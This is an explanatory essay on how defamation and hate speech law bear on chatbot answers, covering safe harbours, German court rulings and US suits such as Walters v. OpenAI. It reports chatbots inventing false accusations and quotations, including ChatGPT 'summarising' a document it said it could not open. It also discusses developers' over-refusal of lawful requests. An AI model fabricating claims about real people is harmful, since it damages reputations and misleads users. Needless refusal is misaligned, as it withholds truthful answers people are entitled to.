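# How hate speech and defamation law shape what chatbots say

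## How speech law reaches a chatbot

Speech law attaches legal consequences to certain statements. The two branches that matter most for chatbots are defamation law, which covers damaging falsehoods about a person, and hate speech law, which covers attacks on groups. Legislators and judges developed both for human speakers, newspapers, broadcasters and, later, websites. Very few of the rules mention chatbots, but they still matter because the companies behind chatbots don't want to lose money or access to markets.

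*Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) describes a hypothetical case. A newspaper reporter writing a feature about a well-known college football player asks a chatbot about his life off the field. The chatbot says he was arrested on suspicion of drunk driving and credibly accused of cheating in high school. Both claims are true of a different player with the same name. The reporter prints them without checking, and the player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company, alleging that the story ruined his chance of a professional career.

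The reporter and the newspaper are the easiest targets for a court order to pay, to stop or to correct the record, since the law has long held people responsible for falsehoods they repeat. The company's responsibility is harder to establish. The law firm Benesch asks whether the platform, the user or no one "published" an answer that appeared only because somebody typed a question. There may also be two companies that could be held responsible. The provider develops the model or chatbot and offers it to others, while a deployer runs someone else's model in its own service, as a clinic does with a chatbot on its website. A chatbot's answer is also harder to correct than a newspaper article, which can be amended. The answer existed only in one conversation, and the next person who asks about the player may or may not get the same mistake.

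### Defamation and hate speech

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or company, communicated to someone else, that damages reputation. EFF's *Defamation*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, gives the usual American elements, which come from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law. The player would have to prove:

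1. a false and defamatory statement about him;
2. communication of it to a third party, without a privilege (a privilege protects some statements even when they are false, such as testimony in court);
3. fault on the publisher's side, amounting at least to negligence;
4. either a specific loss, or a statement of a kind that the law treats as harmful without proof of loss.

Truth defeats the claim. Had the player really been arrested, he would have no case in defamation, however much the article hurt him.

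Hate speech is expression that attacks or incites hatred against a group, and countries differ on whether and when it is illegal. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a broad working definition that covers pejorative or discriminatory language about people because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another "identity factor", in any medium, including cartoons and gestures. It excludes criticism of states, public officials and tenets of faith. The UN says that this is not a legal definition, that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, and that the incitement international law prohibits is a narrower category.

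The Council of the European Union's binding *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group, or a member of it, on grounds of race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. This list is narrower than the UN's because it omits gender, disability and sexual orientation. States may also choose to punish only conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or that is likely to disturb public order.

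A statement does not have to be false to count as incitement. A speaker can incite hatred with opinions, insults or accurate crime figures. Truth matters in a separate offence, which covers people who publicly condone, deny or grossly trivialise genocide and certain other international crimes in a manner likely to incite violence or hatred. But a member state may limit the offence of denial or gross trivialisation to crimes that a court has established in a final decision, so that nobody has to prove the history again at each trial.

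This difference matters to developers because software can often recognise hateful text from its wording alone, but it cannot tell a false sentence about a man's arrest from a true one without information about the man. Hallucination, a fluent statement by a model that its sources or the facts do not support, is therefore mainly a defamation problem. A filter for abusive language would not catch the answer about the football player.

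### Four kinds of legal pressure

Damages are money a court orders the defendant to pay the injured person. In American defamation cases, they cover out-of-pocket costs, lost wages, humiliation and mental anguish, according to the Digital Media Law Project, a legal guide for online publishers. In limited circumstances, a court also adds punitive damages. Some US states withhold certain types of damages unless the plaintiff first asked for a correction or removal, which gives a company a reason to answer complaints quickly.

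An injunction is a court order to stop doing something, enforced by penalties. It can be worse for the company than damages, which it pays only once. An order not to repeat a statement binds the company for as long as it remains in force, and compliance is hard to guarantee because a chatbot generates new wording for each answer.

Hate speech is typically punished with criminal penalties. The EU framework decision requires a maximum prison term of at least one to three years for individuals. It also requires fines for companies, and it lets states ban them from doing business or order them to be wound up. A company is liable if somebody in a leading position committed the offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person let a subordinate commit it. Both routes require a person who committed the offence, and it is unclear who that is when software composed the sentence.

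Regulatory duties backed by fines work differently because they apply to the service as a whole, whether or not anyone sues. The main example is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on online intermediaries. Fines under it run up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, plus periodic penalty payments, according to EU Transition Pathways' information page *Digital Services Act*. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE), a search service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had four months to meet extra obligations, including a duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

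Together, these make up a developer's legal exposure, meaning the cost it expects from the law, including damages, fines, orders, legal fees and loss of a market. Legal fees count because a company can win every case and still pay for its defence. In October 2025, Lambert surveyed the few reported American suits over defamation by AI and found that most had settled or were still in progress.

### Safe harbours and other people's words

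A safe harbour is a rule that shields a service from liability for content that other people supplied. The American one grew out of a problem with an old distinction. A newspaper that repeats a libel (defamation in written form) is as liable as the person who first published it, while a library or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in the publications it carried. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), a study for the US Congress's research service, describes how judges in the 1990s tried to fit early online services into one category or the other. In 1991 a federal court likened CompuServe, which exercised no editorial control over the forum in question, to a newsstand. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had tried to keep its message boards clean with screening software and moderators.

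So a service that removed nothing was safer than one that removed some of the worst material. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for information provided by others. Its central sentence bars treating a service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". A companion clause protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. Section 230 does not shield services from federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

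The European safe harbour is more conditional. Under Article 6 of the DSA, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a hosting service is not liable for what users store as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal content, or acts "expeditiously" to remove it once it knows. A complaint can therefore end the protection, whereas American courts have mostly applied Section 230 even after a complaint. Under the DSA, courts can also order a service to end or prevent an infringement, whether or not the safe harbour applies. The regulation's preamble, in the text from the Council of the European Union, rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post, and says that services do not lose protection merely because they look for illegal content in good faith.

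Both laws are designed for services that carry far more text than their staff could read, all of it written by other people whom the victim can sue instead. There is no such author in the football player's case. Section 230 does not protect a party "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, and the DSA's preamble excludes information that comes from the service itself. Protection therefore depends on whether a chatbot's answer is the provider's own content. Oster and Busch (2026) argue in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* that it generally is.

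### How an answer comes about, and where a developer can step in

Before a chatbot can answer questions, its developer collects a very large body of text and trains a model on it. The model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible. A second phase, called post-training, shapes this general predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and avoids certain content.

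When the reporter types a question, the chatbot's software combines it with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The software may also search the web and add passages from the pages it finds. The model then writes its answer one word at a time, choosing each word with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Other software may check the text before the reporter sees it.

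The mix-up over the two football players could have arisen in training, if the model learned to associate the name with an arrest, or in the search, if the software fetched an article about the wrong man. The remedy differs in the two cases. A website can normally comply with a removal notice by deleting a stored sentence, but in both of these cases the developer has no stored sentence to delete. The developer can only make the chatbot less likely to produce the sentence or block it before it reaches the user, and there are seven places to do so.

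1. Training data. OpenAI filters out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information before it trains a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that such curation greatly affects how a model behaves. But it is slow, since training one new base model can occupy a supercomputer for months, as OpenAI notes elsewhere, and it does little against falsehood: two accurate articles about two men can still yield one false answer.
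2. Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. OpenAI trains its models to avoid answering requests for private or sensitive information about individuals. Customers can also fine-tune a model for their own purposes, as a company OpenAI explainer points out, so a deployer may have this option too.
3. The system prompt. A developer can add a line such as "do not make claims about criminal records without a source" in minutes. The model will usually follow it, though not always.
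4. Retrieval of web pages. The developer can choose which sites the search draws on, drop a bad source or show links beside each claim.
5. The output filter, software that checks or blocks a model's text before the user sees it. It can stop a whole category of text, or any answer that contains a particular name. A block on the name would also stop every true statement about the player, and about his namesake.
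6. Restriction by country. The company keeps the model as it is and switches off a feature, or the whole service, where the law is stricter.
7. Withdrawal of the product everywhere.

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that a single failure does less damage. An outsider who notices that a chatbot has stopped discussing someone often cannot tell which safeguard is responsible.

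### When a law counts as a constraint

A de facto constraint is a limit on outputs that developers adopt because of legal exposure, although no rule states it. For example, no statute forbids a chatbot to discuss a football player's arrest record, but a provider that has paid one settlement might still have its chatbot decline all questions about private people's arrests.

A crude model of that decision is enough for most purposes. Suppose that a certain kind of false answer leads to a legal claim with probability $p$ in a year, that a claim costs the company $L$ on average, and that some change to the system would lower the probability to $p'$. A company that looks only at its own costs makes the change when

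$$(p - p')\,L > C,$$

where $C$ is what the change costs it in engineering, speed and lost customers. For a filter on one name, $C$ is close to zero. For a model that gets facts about obscure people right, it is very large. Users who lose a truthful answer appear in the formula only if they are annoyed enough to leave, which is why one would expect some over-refusal, the declining of requests that are lawful and harmless.

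Under this model, a legal rule constrains a chatbot's outputs only if it changes what the developer does. Severe penalties that nobody enforces leave $p$ near zero, so they don't change the chatbot. But a weak claim that is expensive to defend against can lead the developer to change the product even if no court issues a judgment.

The test is hard to apply because companies have other reasons to avoid ugly or false answers. For example, OpenAI's removal of hate speech from its training data fits European criminal law, but a company might do the same just to make a product that schools and employers will buy. Better evidence would be a change that soon follows a lawsuit or an order, or one that applies only in the country with the strict rule.

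## Whether a chatbot's words belong to its provider

Whether a safe harbour covers a chatbot's answer depends on whose words the answer contains. No safe harbour covers a service's own content, which means statements that the law attributes to the service. Other content comes from outside the company. A service hosts such content when it stores a text at a user's request, as a forum does with a post. It links to the content when it only points to a page elsewhere, and quotes it when it reproduces another person's words and makes clear whose they are.

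A chatbot can mix copied text and its own wording in one reply. Asked about the football player, it might copy a sentence from a local news site with a link, then add in its own words that he is often in trouble with the police. A court can easily assign the copied sentence to the news site. The added remark is harder to assign because no human wrote it, although the model learned to write such sentences from human texts and may have based this one on several of them.

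### The material contribution test

Section 230 does not protect a company that shared in the "creation or development" of a statement, but "development" is hard to interpret. A website that sorts posts by date or corrects their spelling has in some sense helped develop them, and if that were enough to lose protection, the statute would protect almost no one.

The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, adopted a narrower reading in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who wanted to share a home. It required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and gave them a blank box for further comments. The judges denied the company immunity for the questionnaire, because it forced users to supply the information that allegedly broke housing discrimination law, but granted immunity for what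 users wrote in the box. Other courts took from this case the test that a service loses its protection if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful.

A defamatory statement is unlawful because it is false and damaging. If a chatbot attributes one football player's arrest to another, its software has supplied what makes the statement unlawful. It is also hard to name another person who "provided" the information. The reporter typed only a name and a question, and the people who wrote the training texts never accused the second player of anything. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that AI-generated text can go beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and would then have no protection under Section 230. But a remark at a hearing is not binding, and the Court decided the case without interpreting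 Section 230.

Providers can cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) as a precedent. A man had searched Google for his own name and found an extract with the words "indecency with a child" just before it. Those words belonged to the preceding entry in a list of court decisions, which was about an unrelated case. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held Google immune because its software had made only minor automatic changes to text that somebody else had published. A provider could argue that a language model is a more elaborate version of the same process. But every word of the extract was already on the page, whereas a chatbot writes the sentence that connects a person to a crime.

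Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that no single answer fits all systems because both immunity and liability depend on the technical details of the design. They examined the harmful outputs that developers look for when they attack their own models, including false accusations against real people. They reject blanket immunity for AI but find many obstacles to holding anyone liable under American law.

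Two products can look alike on screen but produce their answers differently. One searches the web and shows the most relevant passages unchanged, with a polite sentence before and after. The other has a model rewrite the same passages as a single answer. Only the first product's developer can point to an outside author for every factual claim. The second's developer may still have a case for attributing the answer to outside authors if it instructed the model to stay close to the passages, but that case is weaker if the model fills gaps from what it learned in training.

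Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley therefore ask courts to consider which designs their rulings will reward. If courts protected only quotation, developers would have a reason to build chatbots that quote. Those chatbots would probably invent fewer claims, but they would be less useful to someone who wants an explanation. If courts treated every adjustment of a model as "development", they would recreate the Prodigy problem, because a provider that had trained its model to avoid accusations would look more responsible for the output than one that had done nothing.

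### European safe harbours and German "interferers"

The DSA has three safe harbours, and each depends on what the service does with other people's information. Article 4 covers services that transmit information, such as internet access providers, if they do not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information. Article 5 covers temporary copies that make transmission more efficient, if the service does not change the content. Article 6 covers hosting.

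A generated answer fits none of these protections well. The software selects and changes the information, which rules out Articles 4 and 5, and the user did not provide the answer for storage. A chatbot company may well count as a host, however, for the user's own messages and uploaded files. Protection applies to particular functions rather than to whole companies, so the Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine does not settle whether its answers count as the provider's own words.

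National law decides who is liable where the safe harbours end. Under the German Civil Code, a person whose reputation suffers can demand that the "interferer" (*Störer*) stop, even if the interferer was not at fault. A direct interferer causes the harm itself, while an indirect interferer willingly contributes to harm that somebody else causes. Search engines benefit greatly from being classed as indirect interferers, because they then have to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation.

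A company that adopts other people's content is responsible for it as if the content were its own. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, asks whether a reasonable average user would think the company had visibly taken responsibility for the content. It advises judges to be cautious before reaching that conclusion.

### The Munich judgment

The Regional Court of Munich I applied these rules to generated text in a judgment of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The plaintiffs were a Munich publishing house and an affiliated publisher. When somebody typed the name of the house's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). In January 2026, anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's generative model and shown above the search results. One version began with "yes" and stated that the business was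 known for dubious practices. It listed features of the alleged scam, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and told readers what to do about it.

The overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different company. The warning did not mention the publishers at all.

The publishers complained on 2 February. Google answered the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and referred the publishers to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. Later overviews were different and included a warning not to confuse the business with the dubious company.

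Google argued that it had merely run a search engine. It said it had not adopted the content, because its software had automatically displayed information from other people's websites and the links made this plain to users. It argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, and that the complaints had not shown an obvious violation because it could not know whether the publishers had ties to the other company. Google also produced critical customer reviews of the publisher and argued that no danger of repetition remained because the text had disappeared.

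The court disagreed on almost every point. It noted that, unlike a list of links, the overview summarised and evaluated the results in its own words and under its own headings. Above all, the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. No page connected the publishers with the dubious company. The court attributed these statements to Google because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and alone could influence its algorithms.

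The judgment covers more than hallucinations. Some of the disputed claims, such as that the publisher had failed to unlock digital content that customers had paid for, may have come from real customer reviews. LG München I still held that Google had made them its own because it had used the reviews to formulate new statements that did not appear there in those words. On this reasoning, a paraphrase can be the provider's own content even if nothing in it is invented.

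The court granted only part of what the publishers wanted. It refused to forbid the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google and the publishers had not shown it to be false. It also rejected their objection to a conclusion that readers might draw but that the overview did not contain. Together, the publishers had to pay a fifth of the court costs.

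### Why the older search rulings did not help Google

Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018, that court held that a search engine need not check the pages it finds in advance. It reasoned that people cannot make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that an operator usually has no contact with the authors and so cannot establish the facts. LG München I found that neither reason applied to an AI Overview. Google could compare its own summary with the pages the summary drew on, without asking anyone. People could still find their way through the web with the ordinary results, so a stricter rule for overviews would not endanger search itself.

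The Federal Court's autocomplete decision of 2013 is closer to the facts, because it accepted that Google was in principle responsible for suggestions its own program composed. It still required Google to act only once Google knew of a violation. LG München I distinguished the case on the ground that autocomplete proposes a question while an overview formulates an answer. That difference explains why an overview can do more damage, but it is less clear that it explains why a provider should have to act without a complaint. The Munich court did not quite commit itself to such a duty. It conceded that one might consider a duty to check only after notice, and observed that Google had received notice by email and through its own form.

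The court did reject the limit to obvious violations, because it would leave some victims without a remedy. A person harmed by an ordinary search result can sue whoever wrote the page, but the publishers had no such author to sue because nobody outside Google had made the statement. If Google had to react only to obvious errors, anyone harmed by a false statement that takes some investigation to disprove would have no remedy against anyone. This seems the most persuasive part of the judgment, and it depends on the overview containing a new statement.

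Google's lawyers also argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court responded by citing the law on newspaper headlines, under which a publisher is liable for a false front-page statement that makes sense on its own, even if a reader could discover the truth on an inside page. The overview was likewise complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) cites Pew Research Center findings that Google users click on links less often when an AI summary appears. It also notes that an invented claim has no source for users to look up.

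The court held that Google could not use the DSA's hosting safe harbour because it had done more than host. But it also pointed out that Article 6 lets national courts order a service to stop an infringement even when the safe harbour applies. The publishers wanted only such an order, so they could have won it even if Google had qualified. The finding that the content was Google's own would matter much more in a claim for damages.

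Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* on 12 June that Google had announced an appeal and that the ruling was not yet final. Even a decision on appeal would not settle the law for all of Germany, because the publishers had applied for a preliminary injunction, and such cases cannot go to the Federal Court of Justice. The dispute could reach that court only through a full trial.

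### Agreement in Aachen, disagreement in Berlin

The Regional Court of Aachen soon followed Munich. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the court's order of 24 September 2026 over Google's AI Mode, in which a model answers users' questions. The facts closely resemble those in the case of the two football players. A doctor, until recently a professor at a university hospital, learned from a colleague that AI Mode attributed to him a suspension from work, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits. All of these concerned another former professor. The doctor complained to Google the day he found out, but Google told him it would take no action and did not change its position after a lawyer's letter.

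The Aachen judges adopted the Munich reasoning and added that Google would have learned the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. It is doubtful that a model would reliably correct itself this way, but Google had not tried, and it had known of the problem for almost four weeks. As in Munich, the victim had complained before going to court, so the judges did not have to decide whether a provider is responsible from the first false answer.

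A Berlin court had meanwhile taken the opposite view of who is speaking. In LG Berlin II (2026), decided on 1 June, a perfume company argued that Google was using its trade marks in AI texts that listed cheap imitations of its scents when users asked for them. The court held that Google neither presented the texts as its own content nor adopted them. It reasoned that an attentive user recognises a new format for search results and needs no disclaimer to understand that Google is not creating content. It also found that Google did not steer what the texts contained, since that depended on what other people had published.

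The judgments conflict partly because they apply different laws. A company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and Google does not sell perfume. A claim over reputation has no such requirement. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two judgments, therefore considers them compatible. It notes that the Berlin texts stayed close to the search results, while the Munich overview evaluated them, gave advice and added claims of its own. On this reading, a provider's risk grows as an answer departs further from its sources.

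*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, describes a deeper disagreement and leans towards the Berlin court's view. It argues that search engines have always ranked and organised information automatically, so it is not obvious why putting the result into sentences should turn an intermediary into an author. It also warns that courts would encourage overly restrictive moderation if they treated every generated response as adopted by the provider.

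The first objection has some merit, since the difference between a long extract and a short summary can be slight. But it does not address the Munich case, where the sentences contained a connection that no ranking of the linked pages would have produced. The perfume company could also pursue the sellers of the imitations and the sites that promoted them, whereas the publishers had no one else to pursue. The two courts do contradict each other on what users believe. Neither court relied on a survey of users, and such evidence could well change the outcome of a later case.

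### Answering for a chatbot that one runs

In the Munich, Aachen and Berlin cases, Google could at least argue that its search engine was passing on other people's pages. That argument is harder to make for a chatbot that posts under its own name. On 6 August 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a German user on the social network X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a German campaigning association, with the claim that a high share of its funds came from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

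On 23 September 2025, the Regional Court of Hamburg ordered xAI not to repeat the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). It held that xAI was responsible for the account as its operator and had in any case adopted the statements by presenting them there. The use of AI made no difference. In fact, the judges thought users would give Grok's posts particular weight as statements of fact because Grok described its statements as based on facts.

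The order is short and a weak precedent. The court devoted only a few sentences to attribution, and Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that xAI made no submission on whether the claim was true. The reasoning also relies on a public post on an account that xAI ran, so it does not directly address private conversations. A later OECD report, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, most likely refers to the same order of September 2025, though it is sometimes mistaken for news of a second ruling in March 2026. The report gives no case number and describes the same chatbot, kind of plaintiff and false claim.

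In the Munich, Aachen and Hamburg cases, the company that developed the AI also offered it to the public. The case before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm involved a deployer, Aesthetify, a German cosmetic treatment company with a chatbot on its website to answer questions and arrange appointments. According to Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, the chatbot told users that the two doctors who managed the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. A consumer association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the court ordered the company to stop, although it had already switched the chatbot off.

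The claim concerned misleading advertising under the Unfair Competition Act, not defamation, because the false statements flattered the doctors. But the ruling is stricter on attribution than the Munich judgment. The court held that the chatbot was part of the company's own business organisation, not a "third party". According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the answers count as the deployer's own conduct. Aesthetify therefore could not escape liability by showing that the chatbot had been given only correct data and had garbled it.

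Under this ruling, a business is responsible to third parties for the chatbot it puts on its website, whoever trained the model. The association had sued only the company, so the court did not need to decide what the software's supplier might owe. The ruling does not make the deployer solely responsible. The supplier could still face a claim from its customer under their contract, or perhaps a direct claim from an injured person.

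The result is hard on small businesses like Aesthetify, which could not retrain the underlying model or examine how it worked. It could write better instructions, restrict the topics, add a filter or take the chatbot down. A clinic in this position has good reason to choose a very narrow chatbot and to ask its supplier to promise to cover losses. Prices and contracts would then shift the burden back to the provider, at least where the customer is large enough to negotiate.

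It is uncertain how far the principle extends beyond advertising. Marian Klingebiel, the German lawyer whose account of the ruling appears in Eckert's article, thinks it may extend to data protection and personality rights. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees different courts reaching the same result under different statutes, based on the decisions from Hamm, Hamburg and Munich and a Frankfurt ruling of September 2025 that accepted such liability in principle under competition law. This describes those cases fairly but leaves out Berlin. The Hamm court gave permission for an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) recorded the judgment as not final in June 2026. The Hamm case, unlike the one in Munich, could produce a ruling from the Federal Court.

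### From a quotation to a dictated text

The tests are clearer when applied to different forms of the same accusation. Suppose a local blog falsely reported that police arrested the football player for drunk driving.

The provider has its strongest defense when the chatbot quotes the blog word for word and links to it. The blogger supplied the falsehood, so Section 230 should apply in the United States, much as it did to the extract in *O'Kroley*. A German court could treat the quotation like a search result and require the provider to act only after a clear complaint. Introducing the quotation with "Yes, he is known for this" can weaken the defense because it endorses the claim, and the Munich judges gave weight to an opening of this kind.

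The outcome is less certain if the model summarises the blog's report. An American court might reason that the false accusation still comes from the blogger and that the model's new wording contributes nothing to its illegality. The answer would change if the blog had written that police "allegedly" arrested the player and the model left out that word. In Germany, the Berlin approach would favour the provider, while the Munich treatment of the customer reviews would suggest that the summary is the provider's own content. The argument that victims would have nobody to sue does not apply here, since the player can sue the blogger.

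The case against the provider is strongest when a chatbot combines several pages. If there were no blog, only two accurate articles, one about the player and one about his namesake, neither journalist would have written anything false. The falsehood would arise only when the software joined the articles, as it did with the publishers and the professors, and under the American test that is plainly a material contribution. A chatbot that accurately reports that three websites make the same false accusation is doing something much closer to summarizing.

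When a model answers from memory, it relies on its training alone and shows no source. This weakens one of the Munich arguments, because the provider has no linked pages to compare the answer with, but it strengthens the argument about the victim's remedy, because the player cannot even tell which texts contributed to the mistake. To use Section 230, the provider would probably have to show that the model had reproduced a particular passage by somebody else, which is difficult because the model stores numerical weights rather than labelled documents.

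At the far end of the scale, a user tells the chatbot to write a post accusing the player of drunk driving, and then publishes it. The accusation came from the user, and the chatbot only helped write it. Section 230 is a natural fit here if the model stays within its instructions, but any date, blood alcohol level or witness it adds did not come from the user. Similarly, under German copyright law, a provider can lose control over an output to a user who provokes it, but a simple prompt is not enough. A user who asks whether the player has ever had trouble with the police has not dictated any of the answer. In the Munich case, Google itself suggested even the loaded word "scam".

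## When a false statement by a chatbot is defamation

An American plaintiff who proves that a chatbot's answer is the provider's own content removes a defence, but must still show a false statement of fact, publication to somebody else, fault and harm. Courts developed these elements for sentences that a person wrote, and an editor often read, before publication, whereas nobody at OpenAI or Google reads a chatbot's answer before the user does.

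Plaintiffs have had little success so far. In late 2025, PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* cited a Wall Street Journal report that no American court had awarded damages over a chatbot's answer. Eugene Volokh, a law professor whose posts appear on Reason's *Large Libel Models* page, had counted only nine cases by the summer of 2026. In the case with the most developed ruling, the only person who read the chatbot's answer did not believe it.

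### Walters v. OpenAI and the statement of fact

Mark Walters hosts a radio show about gun rights and speaks for the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT about the foundation's lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington state. The law firm Loeb & Loeb describes the exchange in its case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*. Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and received an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the document, and it replied that it could not open the link. After Riehl tried several more times, it produced a summary anyway, in which Walters was the foundation's treasurer and had embezzled money. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl realised within about ninety minutes that the accusation was false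 and never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI in Gwinnett County, Georgia. In January 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). But on 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, it ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The court found no statement of fact, no fault and no harm, and any one of these findings would have been enough to decide the case for OpenAI.

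The court first found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the answer as describing actual facts. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not read the document, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. OpenAI's terms of use warned that answers could be inaccurate. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT's answers were sometimes made up, and he had a copy of the real complaint.

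Few readers are in that position. The reporter who asks about the football player, for example, has no court file to compare the answer with. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the ruling as reassuring for developers but narrow, because it leaves open what happens when a user does not know that the answer is a hallucination.

States also differ in how they treat a reader's disbelief. The Georgia court gave weight to the fact that Riehl himself did not believe the accusation. In Delaware, a plaintiff has to prove only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that the reader believed it. Judge Meghan Adams pointed this out in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) when Google cited the Walters ruling.

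### Disclaimers and invented quotations

Almost every chatbot carries a notice that it can make mistakes. If such a notice meant that no answer counted as a statement of fact, defamation claims against providers would nearly disappear. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman draws this conclusion from the Georgia court's reliance on OpenAI's warnings. Google made a similar argument to a federal judge in Illinois, Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). The company said that, because of the disclaimers on its AI Overviews, ordinary users would not believe the overviews convey facts.

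Walters's lawyers had anticipated the argument. They called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits before each rumour that it may not be true, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). Volokh likewise argues that a communication can be defamatory even if its readers realise there is a considerable risk of error.

This seems right. A disclaimer covers answers in general, but readers want to know whether a particular answer is true. If a chatbot says that an applicant has a conviction for assault, an employer who knows that chatbots are sometimes wrong still has some reason to believe it. The employer doesn't need to be certain, because there are other applicants. Providers also advertise their products as good sources of information, so it is hard for them to argue that customers shouldn't believe the answers.

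The argument against disclaimers is stronger still when a chatbot invents a quotation. Quotation marks and a named source indicate that the quoted words appear in a particular document. A reader who has seen a notice about mistakes might suspect that the chatbot misread the document, but is less likely to suspect that the document does not exist. The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had made up an interview with a politician and attributed it to ANI. Even professionals have believed such inventions. In one episode that Volokh has followed, a Colorado lawyer cited cases in court that ChatGPT had made up.

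After several years of news stories about fake cases, a court could find that by 2026 a reasonable reader knows that chatbots invent sources as well as facts. Context can change what words mean, and nobody can sue over a claim in an obvious parody, because readers can tell that the whole text is untrue. But a chatbot's disclaimer doesn't show which of its sentences are untrue, and an invented quotation looks exactly like a real one.

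A general disclaimer should count as evidence of how readers understood an answer, but should not by itself defeat a claim over an invented quotation. A specific warning deserves more weight. ChatGPT replied that it could not open Riehl's link before it "summarised" the linked document, and that reply was much more informative than a line in the terms of use. Courts would also need to know which warning a reader saw. Google asked Adams to accept its disclaimers as a known fact, but she declined because she had no evidence of their wording, how prominent they had been or who had seen them.

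### Falsity

When a chatbot invents an accusation, the parties rarely dispute that it is false. Google does not contend that the statements in the Delaware case are true. In *Murray v. Alphabet*, which reached federal court in May 2026, a Utah man alleges that AI Overviews displayed accusations that he had committed sex crimes. He claims that the accusations appear only in the overview. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* notes that his complaint, like most in this field, is not about software repeating errors from the web.

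Defamation is harder to judge when each part of an answer is accurate. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because a summary by its search engine Bing had merged him with Jeffrey Battle, who had gone to prison for conspiring to wage war against the United States. The summary described the educator's career, then used the word "However" to introduce the other man's prison sentence, which made the summary defamatory by implying that they were the same person. The case might have produced the first ruling on facts like those of the two football players, but in October 2024 the court sent it to arbitration, where decisions are usually private.

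A picture can also imply a false fact. In January 2026 a woman brought a class action against xAI over sexualised images that Grok had allegedly generated from her photographs. Her suit includes a defamation claim, on the theory that the images made it look as if somebody had really photographed her that way.

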